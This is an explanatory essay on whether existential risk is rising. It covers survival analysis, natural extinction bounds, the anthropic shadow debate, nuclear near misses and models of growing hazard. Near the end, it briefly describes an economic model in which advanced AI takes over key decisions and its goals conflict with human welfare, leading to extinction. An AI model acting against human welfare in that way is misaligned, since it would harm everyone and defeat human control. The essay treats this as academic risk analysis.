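# Is existential risk rising? How a low risk today can precede a higher one

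## What does it mean to say that existential risk is rising?

Existential risk is the probability that humanity goes extinct or suffers an equally permanent loss of its future prospects. Philosophers, economists and natural scientists study dangers ranging from asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions to nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term an influential definition in 2002, and fellow philosopher Toby Ord brought the subject to a wider public with *The Precipice* (2020). Many writers in the field believe that the risk has grown since 1945, when nuclear weapons first gave people a plausible means of destroying their own civilisation. Others expect wealth and knowledge to reduce it. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about words, because "existential risk is rising" can refer to an increase in any of several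 quantities, which need not increase together.

### The event and its probability

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Permanence separates it from other disasters. Covid-19 may have killed more than 25 million people, but Ord does not count the pandemic as an existential risk in his talk *The Precipice Revisited*. The definition also includes cases where people survive, such as a collapse from which no civilisation ever re-emerges. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which follows Ord, refers to "an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive".

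Exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe is disputed. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys the definitions and asks, among other things, whether to judge an event by what came after it (*ex post*) or by how much it worsened humanity's prospects at the time (*ex ante*). Suppose a war leaves the survivors a one-in-ten chance of rebuilding, and they do rebuild. The war was not an existential catastrophe judged by its outcome, but it may well have been one judged by the survivors' prospects the day after. Extinction is the least disputed case, and the mathematical models treat catastrophe as a single event that either happens or does not.

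A figure for existential risk means little without a time period. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, opens with Bostrom's well-known claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Such a cut would be very small for the risk over the next century, but it can be enormous for the risk over all future time. A millionth of a percentage point is one chance in a hundred million. For humanity to have even that chance of lasting a billion years under a constant risk, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century.

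### From the hazard rate to the chance of survival

To handle time periods properly, researchers use survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, h(t), which here is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at time t, given that none has happened yet. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on the risk of falls, points out that this is a rate, not a probability.

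Over a very short interval of length Δ, the chance of catastrophe is about h(t) × Δ, so the chance of getting through is about 1 − h(t) × Δ. To survive a long period, humanity has to get through every short interval in turn, and the chance of doing so is the product of all those factors. As the intervals shrink towards zero, the product becomes

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

Here S(t) is the survival probability, the chance that no catastrophe occurs before time t. The integral, called cumulative risk, is the area under the hazard rate curve. It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability either. The probability of a catastrophe by time t is 1 − S(t).

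At a hazard rate of 0.01% a year, the cumulative risk over a century is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The survival probability is e to the power −0.01, or 99.005%, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.995%, or about 1%. Multiplying the annual rate by a hundred works here only because the product is small. At 1% a year, it would give a 100% chance of catastrophe within the century, whereas the formula gives 63%. Even at 0.01% a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches about 9.5% over a thousand years and 63% over ten thousand. A 10% risk per century corresponds to a hazard rate of roughly 0.105% a year.

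### Four things that might be rising

Someone who says existential risk is "rising" may mean that it is higher now than in some calmer past period. They may mean that the hazard rate is now increasing. They may mean that the total risk over all future time has increased, so humanity is less likely to reach a long future. Or they may only have noticed that experts' estimates have gone up.

Four invented futures show how far the present level, the direction and the total can come apart.

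| Hazard rate today | What happens next | Cumulative risk over all future time | Chance of never having a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% a year | doubles every century; zero after the tenth century | 1.02 | 36% |
| 0.01% a year | stays the same for ever | infinite | 0 |
| 0.1% a year | stays the same for a century, then zero | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2% a year | halves every century, without end | 0.4 | 67% |

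The present risk is two hundred times as high in the last of these worlds as in the first, but its people have almost twice the chance of a long future. In the second world, catastrophe is eventually certain even though the risk never rises.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if cumulative risk over all future time is finite, which roughly requires the world to eventually grow ever safer. If the hazard rate is high today, indefinite survival depends on this being what the literature calls a time of perils, a dangerous period that ends for good. A falling hazard rate is not enough, because it can fall too slowly. In one of the paper's examples, technology pushes the hazard rate up in proportion to (1 + t) to the power k, while separate safety measures push it down in proportion to (1 + t) to the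 power −2. With k at 0.5, cumulative risk is 2, which leaves a 13.5% chance of survival. With k at 1.5, the hazard rate still falls at every moment, but cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

The hazard rate and cumulative risk can even move in opposite directions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Suppose a society will spend a century at a level that carries a risk of 0.05% a year, then a century at a level that carries 0.2% a year, and will then be safe. Its cumulative risk is 0.25, and its chance of survival is 78%. If it instead skips the first century and jumps straight to the second level, its hazard rate immediately quadruples, and life does become more dangerous. But the society avoids the risk of the first century, so its cumulative risk falls to 0.2 and its chance of survival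 rises to 82%.

Their example in the other direction is a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may well have been much lower then than it is today, so the shock might make the following years safer. But humanity would also have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the past century again.

Two claims in the literature that sound opposed may be compatible. *The Precipice* warns that, as the gap between humanity's power and its wisdom widens, the future is subject to an "ever-increasing" risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress typically makes it less likely that a catastrophe ever occurs, but they concede that it may raise the risk per period in the short run. If the two views disagree, it is about what happens to the hazard rate later on.

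### When only the estimate moves

An estimate of risk can change because the world changes or because somebody learns something. Ord's clearest example is climate change, where both happened within a few years. Many of the direst forecasts were based on RCP 8.5, a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions. Humanity is now on a considerably lower path, partly because governments and firms acted, and their actions reduced the danger itself.

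The second change was in what we know about climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. When Ord wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C with a probability of two-thirds, which left about one chance in six that the true figure was higher. Much of the existential risk from climate change came from that possibility. The panel has since narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C and now considers it 95% likely that the figure is below 5°C. The estimated probability of extreme warming fell, but the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide just as it did before. Ord calls the first kind of change causal and the second evidential.

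Evidence can push estimates up in the same way. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would probably strike the Earth in thirty years, everyone's estimate of the risk would rise sharply on the day of the announcement, even though the asteroid had been on that course for centuries. A historian who plotted published estimates against time might wrongly conclude that the solar system had become more dangerous. A danger can also build up for decades while the estimates stay flat, if nobody is looking for it.

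The asteroid example also shows that the hazard rate can depend on what people know. If the asteroid's course already settles whether it will hit, then in one sense the chance of impact was always close to 100%, and the small annual figures that astronomers quoted before the discovery reflected their ignorance. Greaves counts the choice of probabilities among the open questions in defining existential catastrophe itself. To compare the risk at two dates, we can judge both by the best evidence now available. If the hazard rates for 1950 and today differ when calculated this way, the danger has changed. If an apparent difference disappears, only people's knowledge has changed.

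### Where the danger comes from, and how time enters into it

Natural risk comes from processes that would go on without us, such as supervolcanic eruptions. Anthropogenic risk comes from human activity, and nuclear war is the standard example. The distinction is clear in principle but sometimes hard to apply. Ord reports that credible investigations into the origin of Covid-19 split about evenly on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. The distinction is still useful for judging whether risk is rising, because supervolcanoes erupt no more often now than they did in the Stone Age. If the hazard rate has climbed steeply within a few generations, the likely cause is human activity.

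Risks also differ in how they depend on time. State risk comes from the world being in a certain condition, so it grows the longer that condition lasts. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives the example that without any means of deflecting asteroids, a strike by 2030 is more probable than a strike by 2029. Transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another, and the same entry gives the first development of advanced AI as perhaps the clearest case. This risk begins when the transition begins, and the total does not in general depend on how long the transition takes. Bostrom drew the distinction in *Superintelligence*, where he used the term "step risk". A note in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* explains that Ord calls the same thing "transition risk".

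Human activity can create state risks as well as transition risks. When two countries keep nuclear missiles aimed at each other, the danger is entirely human-made, but it is a state risk because it lasts as long as the standoff does. The EA Forum entry infers that most existential risk must lie in transitions because human activity accounts for most of it, but this doesn't follow.

With transition risk, too, the hazard rate can rise while total risk stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones, in which each risky experiment needed to develop a new technology has its own chance of causing disaster. If there are ten such experiments, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, spreading them over two hundred years gives an average hazard rate of about 0.05% a year, while running them all within twenty years raises it to about 0.5% a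 year. The chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 9.6% in both cases.

### Why the direction matters for timing

Anyone with limited money or effort to spend on protection has to decide when to spend it, and the answer turns on where the hazard rate is heading. Let the cumulative risk be 0.01 in this century and 0.05 in the next, with safety after that, and let a protective programme be able to halve the hazard rate for one century only. Used now, it raises humanity's chance of survival by about half a percentage point. Held back for the next century, it adds about 2.4 points, even allowing for the possibility that nobody is left to use it. With the two figures swapped, the programme should start at once. (How much good a given effort can do also depends on how tractable the dangers are and who else is working on them, so a high hazard rate does not establish that people alive now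 have unusual influence over the long-run future.)

State and transition risks also call for different responses. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, described state risks as needing to be met as fast as possible and transition risks as needing careful, sustainable management. These demands conflict when a new technology would end a state risk but is itself a dangerous transition. Bostrom faced this conflict over AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of a chapter of his book, reports that he judged the state risks of waiting without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it, and that this was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. Someone who thought the state risks were much higher could accept all his other premises and want the hardware sooner.

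Waiting is also risky whenever some dangerous technology already exists. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models in which a society that stops developing is perfectly safe. If the world froze its technology today, the hazard rate would stay at today's level. Even at a constant 0.01% a year, humanity would have only a 50% chance of lasting another 6,900 years.

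## What does humanity's survival so far show about the risk?

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can find its rate by counting cases. Researchers could add up estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known natural hazards, but the total would leave out unknown ones. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids both problems by testing which extinction rates fit how long humans have already survived.

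### An upper bound on natural risk

If the hazard rate from all natural causes together is a constant, μ, humanity's chance of lasting at least t years is exp(−μt). Since humanity has lasted that long, the same expression is what statisticians call the likelihood of μ, a measure of how well each possible value of μ accounts for the record.

Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, which rounds to 200,000. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 500 million. At 1 in a million a year, it would be 82%. Humanity's survival is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate.

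To bound the annual extinction rate μ, we have to choose the lowest likelihood of surviving 200,000 years that we will accept. If we accept 10%, we solve exp(−200,000μ) = 0.1. Cumulative risk is then 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, and dividing by 200,000 gives a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year. If we accept one in a million, cumulative risk can reach 13.8, and the rate is roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have modest confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000 and near certainty that it is below 1 in 14,000. Starting the count earlier than 200,000 years ago gives tighter bounds.

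| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly bound at 10% likelihood | Yearly bound at one-in-a-million likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

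All of these are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. The probability that the rate is above a bound also depends on how plausible high rates seemed beforehand, so a likelihood of 10% does not mean a 10% probability that the rate is above the bound. Several species of *Homo* died out during the two million years covered by the last row, so its figure of 1 in 870,000 is a bound on the risk of losing the whole lineage. It applies to our species only if we face the same risk as the lineage.

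### Other species and known catastrophes

If the bound were badly wrong, similar species should have died out faster than it allows. The highest estimate the paper cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a single species. Another fossil estimate is 0.4, and DNA-based estimates go as low as 0.023. All of these are well below 1 in 87,000. But the highest is above the bound of 1 in 870,000 for the genus, so the mammal data support the bounds for *Homo sapiens* more clearly.

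Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, seem to have died out somewhat faster than typical mammals. Their median span in the fossil record is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the record. These spans imply an extinction risk of around one in a million per year. Even this may overstate the natural risk, since our ancestors probably drove some other hominins to extinction.

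Catastrophes large enough to threaten extinction also look rare. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once in 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Supervolcanic eruptions appear to be more common. One estimate puts those of more than a thousand cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years. If the 1 in 87,000 bound is right, humanity must be able to survive most of them, and it probably can. The eruption of Toba 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past two million years, yet people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great ape species show no population crash at that time.

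### Could survival be misleading?

Only a species that survived could collect this evidence, which creates a bias called an observation selection effect. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, its scientists will always find a long history of survival behind them, however dangerous that history was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could matter. They added a step called "observerhood", the point at which humans become able to study their own past, and recalculated the likelihood given that humanity had survived long enough to reach it. They tried four versions, in which observerhood: came from a single chance event, such as a mutation that made language possible; became more likely as populations grew; required several chance events in a row; or arrived after a fixed number of years.

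If observerhood depends on a single chance step, the correction stays small however long observerhood normally takes. At most, it loosens the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. To see why, suppose that the hazard rate is 1 in 1,000 a year and that observerhood typically takes a million years. Nearly every such species dies out before it has any scientists. The few that succeed do so unusually early, after about a thousand years on average, so their scientists would look back on far less history than our 200,000 years. With two chance steps, or a chance that grows in proportion to time, the typical history is still only about two thousand years long.

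The fixed-time version undermines the bound because it makes early observers impossible. If observerhood takes τ years, the adjusted likelihood is exp(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ is 195,000, that leaves 5,000 years, and the 10% bound rises to about 1 in 2,200 per year. If τ is 200,000, we learn nothing about the risk. The versions with several steps or a growing chance weaken the bound in much the same way if the number of steps is large or the growth is very steep.

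The authors find such a rigid timetable implausible. They needed a sequence of 16 chance steps to undermine their strictest bound, and the probability of observers within the first 10,000 years was then far below one in a trillion. They also note that symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago but appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. If some communities made this change more than 100,000 years before others, its timing can hardly have been fixed.

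### The dispute over the anthropic shadow

This worry gets its name from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). Suppose an eruption on the scale of Toba has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Half of all possible histories contain no eruption, and another 5% contain an eruption that people survive. Among the histories with survivors, only 1 in 11 includes an eruption. Survivors who took that as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor is larger for deadlier events, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, *Anthropic Shadow* concludes that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

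Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already raised the same problem for cosmic events that could destroy the Earth. They used the Earth's age as evidence that did not depend on our survival. If such catastrophes were frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier in the history of the universe than ours did.

The main reply is that survival is itself evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that, given that we have survived, the observed frequency of such events will tend to be lower than the true one. But long survival is also more probable if such events are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is still a good guide to the true one.

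In one of Thomas's examples, which doesn't involve extinction, Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog has a certain chance of barking whenever it sees heads, and it never barks. Because Jacob has counted the heads himself, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about the coin, though it would have suggested few heads if he hadn't been watching. In the same way, once geologists have counted past eruptions, knowing that none of them wiped out humanity gives no further evidence about how often volcanoes erupt. Thomas then imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence never depended on its volcanoes. She can take the geological record at face value. An Earthling who knows all the same facts about the Earth should reach the same estimate.

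Thomas applies this to the observerhood models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the existence of observers as given and asked what 200,000 years of survival added to it. Our full evidence is that humanity survived for 200,000 years and produced observers in that time. The probability of both is exp(−μt) multiplied by the chance that survivors would have become observers by now. The second factor does not depend on μ, so it scales every likelihood equally and does not change how extinction rates compare. On this analysis, the original bound needs no correction, even if observerhood takes a fixed time.

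Toby Crisford had reached a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an EA Forum post. He imagines playing Russian roulette with one of two guns, picked at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player who survives has surely learned something about which gun it was, although they could never have observed their own death. Jonas Moss, a commenter, at first denied this. Crisford answered that a survivor who had learned nothing would be willing to switch guns before a second round. Switching gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, while keeping the same gun gives about a 50% chance.

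Crisford found that the shadow can return under special assumptions: the universe contains many inhabited planets, and we treat ourselves as randomly drawn only from observers at the same point in their planets' history. It is hard to say what "the same point" would mean for aliens. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor (2023) calculated that the two best-known general theories produce no shadow in the case of the Cold War. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers in your world. The self-indication assumption also gives extra weight to worlds with more observers. Taylor supposes that a Cold War has either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, with the two equally likely at the start. For a survivor, both theories give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the 10% figure.

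Philosophers have not settled the general theory. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, proposed another version, in which a reasoner's existence is again part of the evidence. But the dispute makes little difference to estimates of natural risk. Thomas's argument looks stronger if one accepts that Earthling and Martian have the same evidence, and even the correction he rejects would raise the bound by less than a factor of two, unless observers had almost no chance of arising early.

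### Eighty-one years are a short record

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit, which is that their bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. If the hazard rate varies, survival bounds only its average, which is cumulative risk divided by the length of the record. A short dangerous period at the end barely changes an average over 200,000 years.

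Suppose that the hazard rate was negligible until 1945 and has been 1% a year since then. By 2026 that adds 81 × 0.01, or about 0.8, to cumulative risk, which is below the 2.3 allowed under the 10% likelihood bound. Humanity's survival is therefore consistent with a hazard rate 870 times the limit of 1 in 87,000 throughout the nuclear age.

If we use only the 81 years since 1945, the same 10% bound excludes only hazard rates above about 2.8% a year (2.3 divided by 81). Survival over this period is also weak evidence for choosing among the lower rates. The chance of surviving 81 years is 44% at a hazard rate of 1% a year and 92% at 0.1%, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about 2 to 1. For a technology that has existed for ten years, survival excludes only hazard rates above 23% a year.

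So the record is consistent with a steep rise in the hazard rate, but it doesn't show that one has happened. Explaining how a low risk can become a high one requires a model of a growing hazard. The record does limit some claims about natural dangers made worse by modern life, such as a disease that spreads by air travel. Given the paper's most cautious bound on the natural extinction rate, anyone who thinks natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also think modern conditions have made the danger at least 14 times greater.

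Other animals have faced new dangers after surviving for a long time. Many large mammals died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, at roughly ten times the background extinction rate. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt reviews the evidence and sides with the view that human hunters were the main cause in many regions, with climate change contributing. The mammals of the Americas and Australia had no experience of people, so their past survival was a poor guide to how they would fare once people arrived.

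### What smaller disasters can add

Steinhardt mainly studies disasters that humanity survived, which are common enough to count. From Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, he collected 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people alive at the time. Seventeen killed at least 1% within a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of those 17 have happened since 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. A disaster that kills ten times the share of people is roughly a tenth as likely, so Steinhardt puts the base rate for a death toll of 10% at about 0.2% a year, or 5% over the next 25 years.

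These rates depend on what people wrote down. The number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. The jump appears even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt therefore suspects that the apparent peak between 1850 and 1950 is mostly due to better records. His tests found no significant change in the rate between 1500 and 1900.

Since about 1950 the world has been unusually calm. Steinhardt counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second. He thinks improvements in growing and storing food may well last, but he is less sure about peace. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that peace will last. It describes simulations of wars between 1823 and 2003 in which the underlying rate of war never changed. Most of the simulations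 contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940, because very large wars are rare and irregular. Under the same model, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

If disasters that kill 1% of humanity occur at 2% a year, and disasters 100 times as deadly are 100 times as rare, disasters that kill everyone should occur at 0.02% a year, or once in 5,000 years. Over 200,000 years, that would mean about 40 extinctions. Either the pattern breaks down well before 100%, or earlier millennia were much safer than the past five centuries. There are good reasons to expect the pattern to break down. Steinhardt notes that a pathogen that kills too many of its hosts has nowhere left to spread, and that predators usually starve when their prey becomes scarce. Nuclear weapons have no such limit, so we can learn little from counts of famines and plagues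 about how many people a nuclear war could kill.

### Nuclear near misses

Near misses are more direct evidence about the dangers of the past 81 years. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss that lands heads if there is a nuclear war. He counts 66 tails in a row from 1955, which by themselves are consistent with a wide range of odds. But an observer can also learn from whether the coin fell flat at once or teetered on its edge, as it did in 1962 during the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in that crisis at between one in three and even.

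Hellman illustrates this kind of reasoning with Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could have foreseen the danger by combining these figures with data on fires in other aircraft. From similar partial accidents, Hellman judges the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail to be on the order of 1% a year.

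Experts disagree about how close past incidents came to nuclear war. For this reason, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) declined to derive a probability from the 60 incidents they compiled in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*. During the Cuban crisis, for example, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine that was carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and a fellow officer talked him out of it. If so, Hellman thinks it would be reasonable to put the chance of its use at about 25%. Baum and colleagues cite other accounts in which the submarine never came near to launching. Experts also disagree about the period as a whole. *Too Close for Comfort*, a report from the London policy institute Chatham House, concludes from declassified documents and interviews that the world has been lucky. Tertrais (2017), whom Baum and colleagues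 also cite, argues that no incident since the Second World War came close.

Even the number of near misses is uncertain. In the same book as Hellman's chapter, Bennett points out that the people involved have reasons to underreport near misses and occasionally to exaggerate them. A comment on the EA Forum post *the chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* adds that the United States generally declassifies documents after 25 years but other countries are less open, so there have probably been more near misses than we know of.

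Suppose Hellman is right that the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year. Most nuclear wars might leave survivors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider, only as an illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand might end in extinction. At Hellman's rate, that gives an extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, slightly below their 1 in 87,000 limit on natural risk. If the share were one in ten, the risk would be 1 in 1,000 a year. We cannot learn from near misses which share is closer to the truth, because that depends on what would happen after the weapons exploded, above all on how much sunlight the smoke would block and how many people could still grow food.

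## How can a low risk today be followed by a high one?

A base rate predicts the future only if the process that produced it stays the same. A thirty-year-old has a perfect record of survival, but no insurer would use that record to price cover for the next seventy years. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a short paper that applies survival analysis to humanity, notes that human mortality has a constant part and a part that grows exponentially with age. Insurers know this because they have data on millions of people who grew old, but nobody has such data on other civilisations.

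Other species do not seem to become much more likely to go extinct as they age. The same paper reports that extinction rates within a family of organisms look roughly constant over time, a pattern called van Valen's law. In foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with shells, the risk appears to rise with the age of the species, but only from 0.08 per million years at one million years old to 0.17 at forty million. Ageing of this kind is too slow to explain any rise in humanity's hazard rate within a few generations.

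Even someone who assumes that nothing will change has to decide what stays constant. The forum post *a toy model for technological existential risk* uses Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that destroys humanity. So far nobody has drawn one. The post applies Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from its past record. After n draws without a black ball, the chance of at least one in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1).

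If each year since the agricultural revolution counts as one draw from the urn, there have been about 10,000 draws, and the risk over the next century is 1%. If the count starts only 250 years ago, the risk is 28%. With one draw for every year of life lived by every person since 1750, it is 62%, and with one for every billion dollars of economic output, it is 90%. All four figures come from the same history without a catastrophe, but they differ because each assumes a constant risk per draw and counts the draws differently. The author doesn't want readers to take the figures literally, and a commenter objected that the rule always predicts a black ball eventually, even if the urn contains none.

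A hazard rate that is low today could rise steadily, jump when humanity crosses some threshold, or spike during a single dangerous future transition.

### A hazard rate that doubles every twenty years

Suppose the hazard rate is now 0.01% a year and doubles every 20 years. Eighty years ago it was a sixteenth of that. In t years it will be 0.01% × 2^(t/20), so cumulative risk over the next T years is

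0.0001 × (20 / ln 2) × (2^(T/20) − 1)

Over the next century, the last bracket is 2⁵ − 1, or 31, so the cumulative risk is 0.089 and the chance of catastrophe is about 9%. Over the next two centuries, the bracket is 1,023, so the cumulative risk is 2.95 and the chance is about 95%.

| Period | Chance of catastrophe if the hazard rate doubles every 20 years | Chance of catastrophe if it stays at 0.01% a year |
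|---|---|---|
| Past 80 years | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Next 20 years | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Next 50 years | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Next 100 years | 9% | 1% |
| Next 150 years | 41% | 1.5% |
| Next 200 years | 95% | 2% |

Half of the cumulative risk over the two centuries falls in the last 20 years, when the hazard rate rises above 5% and then 10% a year.

Sotos (2017) uses a similar calculation in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. In his model, a number of people or governments each have the means to end civilisation and a small yearly chance of using it. If that number never changes, civilisation has even odds of lasting y years. If it grows at a rate r, that time falls to ln(1 + ry)/r. Growth of 1% a year would cut a time of 600 years to about 190. In the example above, the hazard rate grows by about 3.5% a year, so the time humanity has even odds of surviving falls from 6,900 years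 to 158.

The probability of eighty years without a catastrophe was 99.2% if the hazard rate was constant and 99.7% if it was doubling. The rising hazard fits slightly better because it implies that the past was safer, but someone who started with 50% on each hypothesis should now give the rising hazard only 50.1%.

Waiting would not soon show whether the hazard is constant or doubling. After another century of survival, the evidence would favour a constant hazard by only 1.08 to 1. After 160 years of survival, the ratio would be about 2 to 1, but if the hazard were doubling, it would by then have reached 2.6% a year.

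We also can't infer much from the past 80 years about how fast the hazard might be growing. The chance of catastrophe in the next century is 77% if the hazard doubles every 10 years and 2.7% if it doubles every 40, but in both cases the chance of surviving until now was above 99.5%. An error in the estimate of today's hazard rate matters less than one might expect, because a rate ten times lower would delay the same dangers by only about 66 years.

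### Thresholds and transitions

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that nobody can yet engineer a pathogen capable of causing human extinction, so the present risk from one is zero. In its model, a constant yearly risk begins when people gain that ability. The paper derives this later risk from two groups of forecasters. One group's answers imply 0.00016% a year and the other's 0.023%, more than a hundred times as much. Survival before that point cannot help us choose between the two estimates, because both imply zero risk until then.

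A jump can also follow a long period of low but real risk. If the hazard rate stays at 0.01% a year for another fifty years and then rises to 1%, the chance of catastrophe over the next century is about 40%. During the first fifty years, nobody could tell from survival alone that the rate would not stay constant.

The hazard rate need not stay high after a single dangerous transition. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* treats such a transition as a momentary spike that multiplies the chance of survival by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.9 and the hazard rate is 0.01% a year both before and after, the chance of catastrophe over the century is about 11%, whether the transition comes next year or in ninety years. The day before the transition, people would have a 10% chance of catastrophe the next day, despite a low hazard rate and a long record of safety.

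A transition may be only the start of the danger. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model a world in which advanced AI takes over the most important decisions. They assume that extinction follows at once if the AI's goals conflict with human welfare from the start. But the goals may go wrong later, or the side effects of rapid growth may build up unnoticed. In one version of the model, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Since consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate rises linearly. If it starts at zero, the expected time to extinction is √(π/(2εg)), where g is the growth rate of consumption and ε is the strength of consumption's effect on the hazard rate.

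If consumption grows at 30% a year and ε is 0.0001, the hazard rate rises by 0.003 percentage points each year. The chance of extinction in the first decade is only 0.15%, but humanity's expected lifespan is about 229 years. Surviving the first decade after the transition would therefore be weak evidence that it had gone well. Growiec and Prettner also try a version in which the hazard rate levels off at a ceiling.

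### "Consistent with" and "supported by"

Evidence supports one hypothesis over another when it is more probable under the first. Survival since 1946 is almost equally probable whether the hazard rate has been constant or doubling, so it doesn't support either hypothesis over the other. It is also consistent with a falling rate. If the rate has halved every 20 years to reach 0.01% a year today, the chance of surviving the past 80 years was about 96%. If it keeps halving at that pace, the total risk over all future time is 0.3%.

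*The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), a paper about searching for signs of alien technology, similarly argues that we cannot infer from Earth's past how long human technology will last, and that it might last for a very long time.

Anyone who expects the hazard rate to double has to explain why it would. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, an unfinished draft, assume that the number of groups able to cause a catastrophe grows at about the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. With a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 per group, the probability of a catastrophe in their table climbs from 1.4% to 98.7% in ten years. (They describe a doubling every two years, but the formula they plot doubles the number every 1.4 years.)

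The steep climb follows almost entirely from the assumed doubling. Shovelain and Turchin support this assumption by citing trends such as falling prices for DNA sequencing and growing enrolment in machine learning courses. These trends may well make it easier to cause harm, but they do not measure how many groups could cause a global catastrophe. The draft also suggests that a smaller disaster might halt technological progress first, which would break the exponential trend.

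Exponential growth also gives absurd results if we extend it far enough, which is why Sotos left it out of his main model. In the twenty-year example, the hazard rate after 400 years would be over 10,000% a year, equivalent to one extinction every three and a half days.

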